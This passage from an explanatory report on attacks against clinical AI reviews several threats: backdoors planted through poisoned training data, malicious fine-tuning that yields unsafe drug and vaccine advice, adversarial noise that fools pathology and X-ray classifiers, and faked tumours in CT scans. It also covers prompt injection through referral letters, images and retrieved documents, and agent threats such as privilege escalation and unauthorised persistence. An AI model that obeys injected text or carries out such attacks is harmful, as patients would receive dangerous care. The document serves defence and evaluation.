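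That last result offers limited reassurance, because the corrective examples were German questions with English answers, which targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor makes a model leave out blood thinners would not know to write examples about them. Souly and colleagues also note earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models.

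### Does a larger dataset help?

A larger dataset protects against poisoning only if the attacker needs to control a share of the data rather than a fixed number of items. Suppose 250 poisoned items are enough to compromise a model trained on 10,000, which is 2.5 percent of the data. If the attack depends on the share, a dataset of a million would require 25,000 poisoned items, which few people could plant unnoticed. If it depends on the number, 250 would still be enough, even though they would make up only 0.025 percent of the larger dataset.

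A larger dataset may even make things worse, because it usually has more contributors, and so more places to add poisoned items, and because those items are harder to find. A reviewer who checks 1,000 random items from the smaller dataset should come across about 25 poisoned ones. With the larger dataset, the same check has only about a 22 percent chance of including even one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

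### Malicious fine-tuning

An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can train a sound model on as much bad advice as they like, without having to hide a few bad examples among many, and then pass the altered model on to others. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, using 1,200 discharge notes from the critical care units of a Boston hospital. They had GPT-4 shorten all the notes, then used 1,000 for training and 200 for testing.

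The attacks had three aims: to discourage Covid-19 vaccination, to recommend a dangerous combination of drugs and to order unnecessary scans. In the prompt attack, the researchers added harmful text to the model's standing instructions, which users normally cannot see, without changing the model itself. In the fine-tuning attack, they trained the model on harmful answers. They also fine-tuned versions on clean answers for comparison. The table gives the percentage of test notes for which two of the models made each recommendation.

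| Model and recommendation | Normal | Prompt attack | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: vaccine | 88.1 | 6.5 | 99.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o: dangerous drug combination | 1.0 | 61.2 | 0.5 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o: MRI scan | 29.9 | 93.5 | 45.5 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B: vaccine | 99.5 | 2.5 | 100.0 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.3 70B: dangerous drug combination | 3.0 | 86.0 | 5.5 | 94.5 |
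| Llama-3.3 70B: MRI scan | 36.0 | 95.5 | 46.8 | 98.0 |

These effects are much larger than in the study by Alber and colleagues, as expected when the attacker controls all the fine-tuning data or the instructions. The bad advice also came with fluent reasons. Some attacked models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease, or an MRI scan for an unconscious patient with a pacemaker.

Yang and colleagues then gave clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o three medical question-answering tests and concluded that poisoning had done little or no damage to general performance. That conclusion is slightly generous, because the poisoned versions scored anywhere from 2.7 points higher to 6.5 points lower than the clean ones. But a hospital would normally have no clean version to compare with, and a score of 61 percent instead of 68 wouldn't by itself suggest tampering.

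Yang and colleagues found that the more of the training set they poisoned, the more harmful the advice became, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only at about 75 percent. Their training set had 1,000 notes, so 75 percent was 750 notes, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the share of poisoned notes from the effect of their number. The finding therefore may not contradict the 250-document study, even though it seems to.

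The two attacks themselves probably also differ. In the 250-document study, the trigger appeared only in poisoned documents, so no clean document contradicted them. Yang and colleagues used no trigger, and their clean and poisoned examples gave opposite answers to the same question. The share of poisoned examples is therefore likely to affect which answer the model learns. A large, clean dataset may be a fair defence against bad advice on a common question, even if it does little against a backdoor.

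### Do 100 to 500 samples suffice for all clinical AI?

Abtahi and colleagues make the much broader claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI whatever the size of the dataset, typically with success rates of 60 percent or more. In their hypothetical opening example, an insider adds about 250 images to a training set of a million, and a radiology tool starts to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. The eight attack scenarios that follow are also hypothetical. Abtahi and colleagues ran no attacks themselves. Their evidence is a review of 41 security studies, which they summarise by type of model.

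| Type of model | Poisoned samples | Success rate | Setting of the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 250–500 | 60–80% | Standard language datasets |
| Language model trained on human feedback | 100–250 | 60–75% | Controlled experiments with synthetic feedback |
| Convolutional network (a common design for image classifiers) | 100–500 | 70–95% | General image collections and "some medical imaging datasets" |
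| Vision transformer (a newer design for images) | 200–400 | 65–85% | General vision benchmarks |
| Language model with federated fine-tuning | 250 | At least 60% | Simulated federation |
| Agent that learns from rewards | 150–300 | 65–80% | Simulated environments |

Only one row mentions medical data, and it doesn't name the datasets. None describes a clinical tool in use.

The citations for the rows raise further doubts. For the first row, Abtahi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues. Souly and colleagues describe the experiment in that paper as an attack on the language model T5, in which 100 poisoned examples gave chosen words and phrases a negative meaning. The row's model sizes, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, instead match the 250-document study. But the models in that study were trained on billions of tokens (words or parts of words), and the row lists 1 million to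 100 million. The row on federated fine-tuning also cites Wan and colleagues, although the experiment involved no federation, as Souly and colleagues describe it. The row on vision transformers cites a 2018 paper, published about two years before researchers introduced that design. A footnote lists ten more studies from a supplement but does not match them to rows.

The broader claim may still be right. Researchers have planted backdoors in several kinds of model, and there is no obvious reason why a network trained on X-rays would be safer than one trained on photographs. But for radiology, the range of 100 to 500 is a projection from other fields. Abtahi and colleagues give medium confidence to a related scenario, in which an insider poisons a pneumonia detector, and they define medium confidence as support from analogous studies in related domains. Their estimate that hospitals would take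 6 to 12 months to notice is expert judgement.

### Federated learning

Hospitals often want to train a model together without pooling their patients' records. In federated learning, a coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the model. The hospital trains it on its own records and sends back only the changes to the parameters. The coordinator combines these changes, usually by some kind of average, and sends out the new version for another round.

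In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This protects privacy, but it also means that nobody can inspect anyone else's data. Abtahi and colleagues consider a project in which 50 hospitals contribute 20,000 samples each. If one hospital's data includes 250 poisoned samples, they make up 1.25 percent of its own data but only 0.025 percent of the combined data. The staff at that hospital are best placed to notice, but the attacker may be one of them. A dishonest participant can also leave the data alone and alter the changes it sends back.

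The usual countermeasure is robust aggregation, which combines the changes in a way that limits the influence of any that look extreme. It should stop a crude attempt to wreck the model, but Abtahi and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers got around it by keeping their changes within the normal range. In medicine that range may be wide, because a children's hospital and a cancer centre will send back very different changes even when neither has been tampered with. If the coordinator sets tight limits, it may discard what the model most needs to learn from unusual patients.

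It is less clear how many poisoned samples would be enough. If changes from 50 hospitals are averaged with equal weight, one hospital's changes count for only 2 percent in each round, so a backdoor might fade unless the attacker exaggerated that hospital's changes. The 250-document study did not test this, and the 2026 framework's figure of 250 has the doubtful citation described above.

### What the defences catch and miss

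Provenance records show where each item of training data came from, who changed it and when. They can reveal a file that somebody swapped after approval or a source that nobody recognises. After an attack, the developer can use them to find everything that came from one contributor and retrain without it. They do little against an authorised technician who deliberately mislabels scans, or a website owner who publishes false content, because the record will correctly identify the source. Abtahi and colleagues add that hospital archives often have no such records, so a developer using old scans may have nothing to check.

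Anomaly detection looks for items that differ from the rest. It would probably catch the gibberish in the 250-document study, and it can catch duplicates, impossible values and many wrong labels. A well-written false article is much harder to spot because it resembles the true ones. False alarms are also a problem, because real data is full of oddities, as Souly and colleagues note. Clinical notes surely are too, given their abbreviations and typing errors. Finding a coordinated campaign may also require comparing many patients' records. HIPAA permits this under certain conditions, but Abtahi and colleagues report that most institutions avoid doing it with identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules.

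A check against a medical knowledge base examines the model's answers, so it can catch false claims whether they come from poisoning or ordinary mistakes. Alber and colleagues' check still missed about 8 percent of the malicious content in their own simulation. This kind of check is also likely to miss harm that involves no false statement. A summary that leaves out a patient's blood thinner may be correct in every sentence, and recommending an unnecessary MRI scan contradicts no established fact about MRI scans. A text checker also cannot tell whether an image classifier has overlooked a tumour.

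Developers can also examine the model itself. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned fine-tuning tended to produce larger changes in a model's parameters. When they scaled down the largest values, the success rate of the X-ray attack on Llama-3.3 fell from 100 to 72 percent, but other attacks were less affected. A hospital would need a clean version of the model for comparison to use the size of these changes as a warning sign. Customers who can reach the model only through a vendor's website cannot see its parameters.

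Rewording the input before it reaches the model needs no such access. It reduced the success of the fine-tuning attacks on GPT-4o by an average of 43 percent. When the attackers included reworded examples in their training data, the reduction shrank to about 10 percent, and it disappeared for Llama-3.3.

Abtahi and colleagues favour running several different models side by side and having clinicians investigate patterns of disagreement. They say their system, MEDLEY, is unvalidated and that nobody has assessed its cost. The idea is sound if the models learned from different data, because an attacker would then have to poison several datasets to go unnoticed. It would be much weaker if the products came from different vendors who had all built on the same model, and a hospital may have no way of knowing whether they had.

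## How can an altered scan or record make a sound model give a wrong answer?

Evasion is altering an input, such as a scan on its way to a classifier or the wording of a note, so that a sound model gives a wrong output. The attacker does not need to tamper with the model or its training data, so clean training data does not prevent evasion.

### Many small changes in the same direction

Call the original image x and the model's answer f(x). The attacker looks for a change, δ, such that

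f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where no pixel changes by more than ε

Researchers keep the bound ε, called the attack's budget, small so that x + δ looks the same as x to a person. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ε of 0.01 lets the attacker make each pixel lighter or darker by up to 1 percent of the full range.

A change that small to one pixel has little effect on a model's answer, but changes to many pixels can add up. A very simple model might multiply each of 50,000 pixel values by a weight, either 0.002 or −0.002, and add up the results. A total above zero means "disease", and one patient's scan scores 0.6. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00002, but together they lower it by 1, to −0.4, and the answer becomes "healthy". If the attacker instead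 chose at random whether to darken or lighten each pixel, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by less than 0.005.

Real classifiers are more complicated, but many of their parts behave like this sum when the changes are small. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the usual explanation for evasion, which researchers still don't fully understand.

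Models that work from patient records are vulnerable too. A sepsis model with 30 inputs lets an attacker combine far fewer small changes than a scan does, so each change might have to be larger and easier to notice, but the model is still worth testing. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) included evasion in a set of security tests for models that predict deaths in intensive care or classify breast tumours from tables of measurements.

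### What the attacker has to know

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which way to change each pixel. Without a copy, they can train a substitute and hope images that fool it also fool the real model. Finlayson and colleagues tried both methods in 2018, with a budget of 0.02, on classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

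| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Altered using the model itself | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Altered using a substitute | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |

Each classifier chose between two answers, and under attack they all did worse than a coin toss. The substitute models had the same design as the real ones, which an outsider might not be able to match. But Finlayson and colleagues point out that most successful medical image classifiers build on one of a few well-known designs.

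Some attacks need only the model's final answer. The attacker sends many slightly different inputs and watches for the answer to change. A vendor could make this harder by limiting the number of requests. Someone who sends a hospital one scan and never sees the result can't use this kind of attack.

Federated learning makes attacks easier because every participating hospital has a copy of the model. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of medical models that handle both images and text, assumes that an attacker has compromised one of those hospitals and can therefore see all of the model's internal workings.

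### Tests on current pathology models

Newer and much larger models have the same weakness as the 2018 classifiers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, tested seven foundation models, which are general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. They used one of them, UNI2-h, and 900 images of colorectal tissue to create a single pattern of faint noise in about 13 minutes. They then added this pattern to all 7,180 images in a test set from 50 other patients and had the models sort the images into nine tissue types. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 20, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 8 percent of the range.

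| Model | Did the attacker use it to make the pattern? | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Yes | 97.4 | 12.3 |
| Virchow2 | No | 97.2 | 25.5 |
| Prov-GigaPath | No | 96.4 | 48.7 |

Guessing at random among nine types would be right about 11 percent of the time. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, as expected from the simple sum above. The pattern also worked on images from other collections, lowering the models' accuracy by 16 to 52 percentage points on one of them.

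These tests measured how well the models recognise tissue in small squares of a slide, a narrower task than diagnosing a patient. The researchers also attacked SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about whole slides, with a pattern they made using SlideChat's own image component. Its overall accuracy fell only from 54.2 to 49.1 percent, but its accuracy on whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which guides breast cancer treatment, fell from 79.3 to 60.6 percent.

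### The argument from billing

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) explains why someone would alter a model's input. US doctors and hospitals want insurers to pay as much as possible, while insurers want to pay as little as possible. Each side already adapts its behavior to the other's software. Some providers "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than they performed. Other adjustments are harder to condemn. For example, a medical society advised doctors to list the component diseases of metabolic syndrome instead of using its billing code in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination of metabolic syndrome and obesity.

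Finlayson and colleagues expected the same contest to extend to images. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier labels it malignant. A dishonest dermatologist might first send photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer starts to check that each photograph shows the right patient, the dermatologist might then invisibly alter the right patient's photograph. Rewording text can also change a model's output. In one hypothetical example, replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" changes a patient's predicted risk of opioid abuse from high to low.

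Insurers could also alter images so that fewer patients qualify for surgery, and drug companies could alter them to improve their trial results. The article gives good evidence of motive, since medical fraud was already a $250 billion industry, but no evidence of actual attacks. It acknowledges that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack in health care.

### Adding and removing tumours

An attacker can also change what an image shows. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds lung tumours to CT scans or removes them by filling in a small part of the scan to match the surrounding tissue. To show that an attacker could reach real scans, they covertly attached a device to a CT scanner in a working hospital, then intercepted and altered images on the network.

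Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that researchers had added tumours to 30, removed them from another 30 and left 20 unchanged. The radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours and 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. A screening model that had won a $1 million competition was wrong on all 30 scans with added tumours and 26 of the 30 with tumours removed.

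The radiologists then read 20 more scans after learning of the attack. Its success rate was 70 percent for added tumours and 90 percent for removed ones according to the results section, but 60 and 87 percent according to the introduction. This part of the study had only 15 readings of each kind, but it suggests that a warning helps doctors spot a false tumour more than it helps them notice a missing one.

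Mirsky and colleagues had to train their own image generators, which took 26 hours each, but general-purpose AI models now make convincing X-rays on request. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, asked four radiologists to pick out the fakes in a mixed set. The radiologists caught 56 percent of the images that the models had made from a text description, but only 34 percent of those made by adding disease to a real, normal X-ray. In another study, described in RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), only 41 percent of 17 radiologists noticed anything odd before the researchers told them that some X-rays were fake. Once they knew, they correctly judged whether an X-ray was fake about 75 percent of the time.

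An evasion attack makes the model misread an image that still shows the patient's actual condition. A falsified scan misrepresents the patient's condition, so the model can describe the image accurately and still give a wrong answer. Making the model more robust would not help, because it would still report a tumour that had been added to the scan. The hospital needs a way to detect that the scan has changed since the scanner produced it.

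### Why not do something simpler?

Someone who can alter a scan in a hospital's archive could also delete it, swap it for another patient's or rewrite the report. Any of these could harm the patient, and none requires machine learning. Outsiders who break into a hospital therefore usually have little reason to alter a scan to fool a model. A criminal who wants money can use ransomware, and someone who wants to hurt a patient might find it easier to change a drug dose.

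The objection is much weaker for fraud, because the attacker is often the person who is supposed to send the image. The dermatologist gains nothing by deleting a photograph. Swapping it for another is risky, because skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, and an insurer could check them against earlier ones. Evasion preserves those distinctive features. The dermatologist could also use evasion only on photographs of borderline moles, where experts disagree, so that a human auditor would have trouble proving fraud.

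Cruder edits also work less well. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers covered part of each test image with a patch from a real image of the opposite class, and the classifiers were still right 67.5 to 92.1 percent of the time. When Mirsky and colleagues used software to paste real tumours into ten healthy scans, a radiologist who knew to look for fakes identified all ten but also called three genuine scans fake.

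This reply works best when software makes the decision and nobody looks at the image, as in an insurer's automated check or a screening tool that issues results on its own. If a radiologist reads every scan, evasion will often fail because the disease is still visible, unless the radiologist trusts the software too much. To fool both the radiologist and the software, the attacker has to falsify the image.

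### Training on altered images

The main defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the developer creates altered images, gives them the correct labels and trains the model on them so that it learns to give the same answer for x + δ as for x. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), a preprint, tested this on five image collections with a budget of 4 on the 255-point scale. Under attack, ordinary models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for each class) of 0 percent. Adversarially trained models scored between 57 and 74 percent, compared with 73 to 84 percent on unaltered images.

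Adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat worse at its ordinary job. Models pick up faint patterns that help with diagnosis but that an attacker can easily disturb. The training reduces the model's reliance on these patterns, so it loses some useful information. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, concludes that the method rarely restores a model's original performance and often lowers its overall accuracy. If a screening tool's accuracy fell from 92 to 89 percent, 300 more patients in every 10,000 would get a wrong answer, even if nobody attacked it. That loss could be acceptable for an insurer's fraud check, but it is not worthwhile for a tool whose results a radiologist always checks.

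A developer may also harden a model against one kind of attack but leave it vulnerable to another. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) found that adversarial training made models substantially more robust, but warned that testing with standard attacks may understate a model's vulnerability to realistic changes made with an image generator.

Other defences try to clean or flag images before they reach the model. In the pathology study, blurring the images removed much of the attack's effect, but it also removed detail that pathologists need. The attack worked again once the researchers designed the pattern to account for the blurring. They also trained a small detector that caught 99.7 percent of altered images and wrongly flagged 1.3 percent of clean ones. At that rate, 10,000 clean images would produce about 130 false alarms, so if attacks are rare,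 nearly every alarm will be false.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a preprint on radiology images, claims that its method has very high detection rates and that attackers cannot adapt to it. Other researchers should try to break the method before a hospital relies on it, because earlier promising defences failed quickly when someone tried to break them.

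### Authenticating the image

Software can also look for falsified scans, but the detector is itself a model that an attacker can fool. *Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures* reports that small changes cut one detector's accuracy on non-medical images from 99.8 to 35 percent.

Authentication avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the image looks. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one pixel changes the code. Finlayson and colleagues suggested in 2019 that hospitals store a hash when they capture an image and compare it with the hash of the image that reaches the model. With a digital signature, the scanner also uses a secret key to sign the image, so the hospital can check which machine produced it. Authentication detects falsification, and also evasion if the attacker changes the file after capture.

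Mirsky and colleagues considered digital signatures the best way to detect tampering. The standard file format for medical images already supports them, but as of 2019 the team had not seen an image archive that used them. One archive supplier with more than 2,000 installations told the team that its hospitals did not encrypt images on the network because doing so was "not common practice". In March 2026, RSNA still listed signing images at capture among the recommended solutions.

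A signature cannot reveal tampering before capture. An eye doctor could put a specially designed sticker on the camera lens, and the camera would sign every misleading photograph it took. A dermatologist may only need to hold the camera at a particular angle, because researchers have fooled image classifiers by rotating pictures. For pathology, Wang and colleagues suggest scanning a suspicious glass slide again. If the new image passes the detector, someone probably altered the first one in the computer systems. If it fails, scanning a known clean slide shows whether the problem is the scanner or the patient's slide.

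Hospitals would also need a rule for unsigned images from other clinics. Refusing them would delay care, so it might be more practical to mark them as unverified and have a person read them before anyone uses a software result. A valid signature shows only where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, so checking signatures would not stop a genuine document or image that contains hidden instructions for a language model.

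## How can text hidden in a record take over a language model or an agent?

The hostile referral letter described earlier is an example of prompt injection, in which a language model treats text as instructions even though it arrived as a request or as data. Researchers have made the attack work in every medical set-up described below, but how often it works depends heavily on the model, the wording and where the text enters.

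### One stream of text

When a clinician asks for a summary, software combines the vendor's standing instructions, the clinician's request and the text of the record into one sequence. The model calculates which word is likely to come next, adds it and repeats the calculation. Any part of the sequence, including the record, can influence the result and act as an instruction.

Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the vendor's instructions priority. But a marker is only more text in the same sequence, and models learn the priority from examples, so they follow it most of the time but not always. In conventional software, when a form asks for a surname, a well-written program passes whatever the user types to the database as a value, and the database never runs it as a command. Language models have no equivalent of that rule. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025),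 in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, consider the weakness fundamental to these models and hard to fix for this reason.

Medical records make the problem worse because they are full of legitimate instructions. A summariser should pass on a sentence such as "Stop the blood thinner five days before the procedure", and an agent might be right to act on it. A filter that treated every instruction as hostile would block much of a clinic's correspondence.

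### From fax to summary

The cardiology clinic from the first section receives its referral by fax this time. The hostile passage is in an attachment that the referring practice got from someone else.

| Place | What happens | What is visible there |
|---|---|---|
| Referring practice | Staff fax the letter and the attachment | An ordinary referral with some extra pages |
| Front desk | A clerk matches the pages to a patient and files them | A name, a date of birth and a reason for referral |
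| Text recognition | Software turns the page images into text | Every legible word, including small print |
| Summariser | The model receives its instructions, the request and the text | One sequence that includes the hostile passage |
| Cardiologist | She reads the summary and plans a procedure | A fluent paragraph that doesn't mention the blood thinner |
| Security team | Staff review the logs | A valid login and a normal request |

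The clerk is probably the last person who will look at the page, and clerks don't read attachments for their clinical content. The cardiologist could open the original, but the clinic bought the summariser to save her from reading it.

A fax may blur small or faint text until the software cannot read it, so an electronic document or patient portal message is probably an easier route. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide lists all of these routes, along with intake forms and clinical notes. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) point out in *The Model Knows Better* that staff often copy text from earlier notes, so a passage that enters the record once could reappear months later in a trusted doctor's note.

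### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the hostile text is part of the request to the model. The review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user whose request overrides the developer's rules and produces a list of patients with HIV. The user may also be the victim, because malicious software in a web browser can add text to a message before it leaves the computer.

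In indirect injection, the text is in material the model processes for someone else, such as the referral letter. Logins and permissions offer some protection against a hostile user, but they do little here because the user is a cardiologist who is authorized to request a summary.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives attackers another route. When someone asks a question, a RAG tool fetches documents from a collection, such as the hospital's treatment guidelines, and gives them to the model with the question. An attacker who gets a document into that collection can reach every clinician whose question brings it up, whereas a hostile letter normally affects one patient. The document may contain instructions, which is also indirect injection, or it may give the wrong dose. Unlike poisoned training data, a poisoned reference document leaves the model unchanged, so deleting the document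 stops further harm.

In jailbreaking, a user tries to get around a model's safety rules, for example by presenting a dangerous request as fiction. Yang and colleagues note that people on Reddit have shared prompts that defeat the safeguards of commercial models. Unlike a jailbreaker, who wants the harmful answer, the victim of an injection doesn't know that anyone asked for one. Malicious fine-tuning, covered earlier, changes the model itself and needs no hostile text in the record.

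### Medical advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when someone alters a patient's messages to a chatbot, in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*). They wrote 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant woman with nausea, and ran each one three times on three small commercial models, with and without an attack. The attack added hostile text to the patient's third message, and the researchers recorded whether the model's next main recommendation was unsafe.

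The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4 percent), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. The attack succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and 83 percent of the time against Claude 3 Haiku. Two exchanges later, the bad advice persisted in 69 percent of the attacked conversations.

For red ginseng and some opioid prescriptions, the researchers added text that tailored the recommendation to the patient's circumstances. For more dangerous drugs, the text cited invented studies or guidelines. Claude 3 Haiku still refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which is known for causing birth defects, to the pregnant patient, while the other two models recommended it every time.

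Lee and colleagues report that 33 of 36 attacks succeeded in the most harmful scenarios, but this appears to be a mistake. They list five such scenarios, which makes 45 attacks. The failures they describe imply that 42 of those succeeded, so the success rate would be about 93% rather than 92%.

The attack in this study requires access to the patient's browser or to software between the patient and the model, which the sender of a fax doesn't have. It also puts the text in the request, where models normally receive instructions. The results are therefore good evidence about attacks through a compromised chatbot, but weaker evidence about attacks through text hidden in a letter.

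### Writing inside medical images

Models that accept pictures can also read words in them. Clusmann and colleagues collected 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and skin photography. They asked four general-purpose models from 2024 to describe the images, then made 594 attempts to get the models to overlook the cancer. They put the hostile text in the request, in the image itself or in the image before it.

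| Model | Cancers missed without an attack (%) | Cancers missed with an attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 | 67 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 | 51 |

The success rate is roughly the increase in missed cancers. Even without an attack, the models missed 17 to 41 percent of conspicuous tumours (first column), so they are not fit for diagnosis.

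Some of the text was too faint or too small for a person to notice easily. This made little difference to the harm with GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text worked much less well on the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14 percent of cancers when the text was faint, compared with 69 percent when it was obvious. A scan from an outside clinic can therefore carry an injection that a radiologist would probably not see, though its success depends on whether the model can read it. Unlike evasion, this attack doesn't require changing any pixel of the tumour.

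### Obedience and harm

Counting how often a model follows injected text can be a misleading measure of the risk to patients. Suppose a hostile document tells a model to cite a fictitious guideline and to double a dose. One model cites the guideline but gives the right dose, and another doubles the dose without citing the guideline. Each followed one instruction, but only the second model is likely to hurt the patient.

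*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of tests) with 9,697 medical items. A separate language model grades each answer for clinical harm from 0 to 4. The attack is in the user's question in 644 items and in a retrieved document in 582. The rest contain no attack, so researchers can also check whether a defence makes a model refuse ordinary questions.

MPIB reports two rates. The attack success rate is the share of answers graded 2 or higher, and the clinical harm event rate is the share graded 3 or higher. Despite its name, the attack success rate also measures harm, but it includes moderate problems, often with framing or citation, while the clinical harm event rate counts only severe ones. Lee, Jang and Choi tested each of 13 openly available models on 67 direct attacks and 64 retrieved documents. The table shows results for four of the models, in percent.

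| Model | Direct: moderate or worse | Direct: severe | Retrieved: moderate or worse | Retrieved: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 79.1 | 68.7 | 59.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 94.0 | 86.6 | 59.4 | 37.5 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 74.6 | 67.2 | 56.2 | 26.6 |
| Meditron 70B (medical) | 97.0 | 94.0 | 81.2 | 53.1 |

With retrieved documents, the first two models had the same attack success rate, which uses the lower threshold, but one gave severely harmful answers in 1 of 64 cases and the other in 24. A hospital that saw only the attack success rate would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

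Training on medical text gave no obvious protection. Four of the six medical models did worse on severe harm from retrieved documents than every general-purpose model, though some, such as Meditron, were also among the oldest in the test.

The absolute figures may be too high. The grading model produced an unusable verdict about 27 percent of the time, and the benchmark counts those answers as unsafe. Two other grading models agreed with the main one on severe harm from retrieved documents in only 75 to 79 percent of cases. The tests also start after the tool has fetched the hostile document, so they don't measure how hard it is to get one into a hospital's collection or have it retrieved.

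### Poisoned reference material

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, studied a system that fetches similar X-rays and their reports before it answers a question about a new X-ray. They assumed that the collection it searches accepts regular contributions, as some medical databases do, and that an attacker can add material but cannot change the model. The attacker's additions included false reports, synthetic X-rays, and images paired with reports that contradicted them.

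On one public set of chest X-rays, the medical model LLaVA-Med-1.5 was 75.5 percent accurate without retrieval and 86.7 percent accurate with a clean collection to retrieve from. When the researchers poisoned 35 percent of the material with a mixture of false text and images, accuracy fell to 71.2 percent and the F1 score fell from 79.0 to 51.4 percent. They tested two models on two sets of X-rays, and in all four combinations the model was less accurate with the heavily poisoned collection than with no retrieval. False text alone did more damage than false images alone.

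Zuo and colleagues conclude that even one hostile item can steer an answer, but their main results are for poisoning rates of 15 and 35 percent, which don't show that one item is enough. An outsider would struggle to replace a third of a hospital's reference material unnoticed. One item may still be enough for rare conditions, because a retrieval system passes only a few documents to the model. If the hospital has two documents on an unusual drug, a third with a false dose has a good chance of being retrieved.

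### Do newer models resist better?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the models in these studies. Their most recent models in these studies are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Lee and colleagues tested in October 2025 only on the thalidomide scenario. None of the three recommended the drug without an attack, but under attack GPT-5 and Gemini recommended it in all five runs and Claude in four of five.

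The researchers refined the attack after Claude 3 Haiku refused, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not necessarily the weaker model. Five runs are also too few to rank the models, because four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30 to 99 percent.

Openly available models may be improving. Sakib and colleagues ran a recent one, Qwen3.8-27B, on all 582 of MPIB's retrieved-document attacks. It gave moderately or severely harmful answers in 28.9 percent of cases, while three models from the older Qwen-2.5 family did so in 53 to 61 percent of cases on the smaller test set. A different model graded the answers, which may explain part of the gap. Even if the whole improvement is real, a summariser that fails on more than a quarter of hostile documents needs other protection. A hospital should ask for results on the exact version it will use, and ask again when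 the vendor changes the model.

### When the model can act

If the cardiology clinic replaced its summariser with an agent that reads referrals, updates the medication list and books procedures, the same hostile passage could make the agent delete the blood thinner from the list. A careful doctor can catch a false summary by checking the chart, but once the chart itself is wrong, the next doctor, the pharmacist and the software that warns about drug interactions all rely on the wrong medication list.

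HSCC therefore treats what a system can do as a separate question from how much it can decide. Its guide points out that a tool with little independence but access to other software may be more dangerous than a more independent one without it. HSCC lists five threats to agents:

| Threat | What happens | HSCC's example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool for the wrong purpose | A documentation agent looks up unrelated patients |
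| Goal hijacking | Hostile input changes what the agent is trying to achieve | Indirect injection makes a triage agent misjudge urgency |
| Privilege escalation | An agent gets another agent to do what it may not do itself | A documentation agent has an administrative agent change system settings |
| Feedback manipulation | False feedback distorts the agent's self-correction | An agent keeps escalating a case that isn't urgent |
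| Unauthorised persistence | The agent keeps information beyond the session it was for | Stored patient data affects a later, unrelated session |

Privilege escalation is easy to miss in a review that looks at one product at a time. Each agent may have sensible permissions, but the documentation agent effectively gains the administrative agent's permissions if it can send that agent requests that nobody checks. Hostile text can also travel this way, since one agent's output is another's input. With persistence, the harm may come weeks after a letter arrived, because an agent stored a hostile passage from it as a useful fact about the patient. Deleting the letter won't remove that copy.

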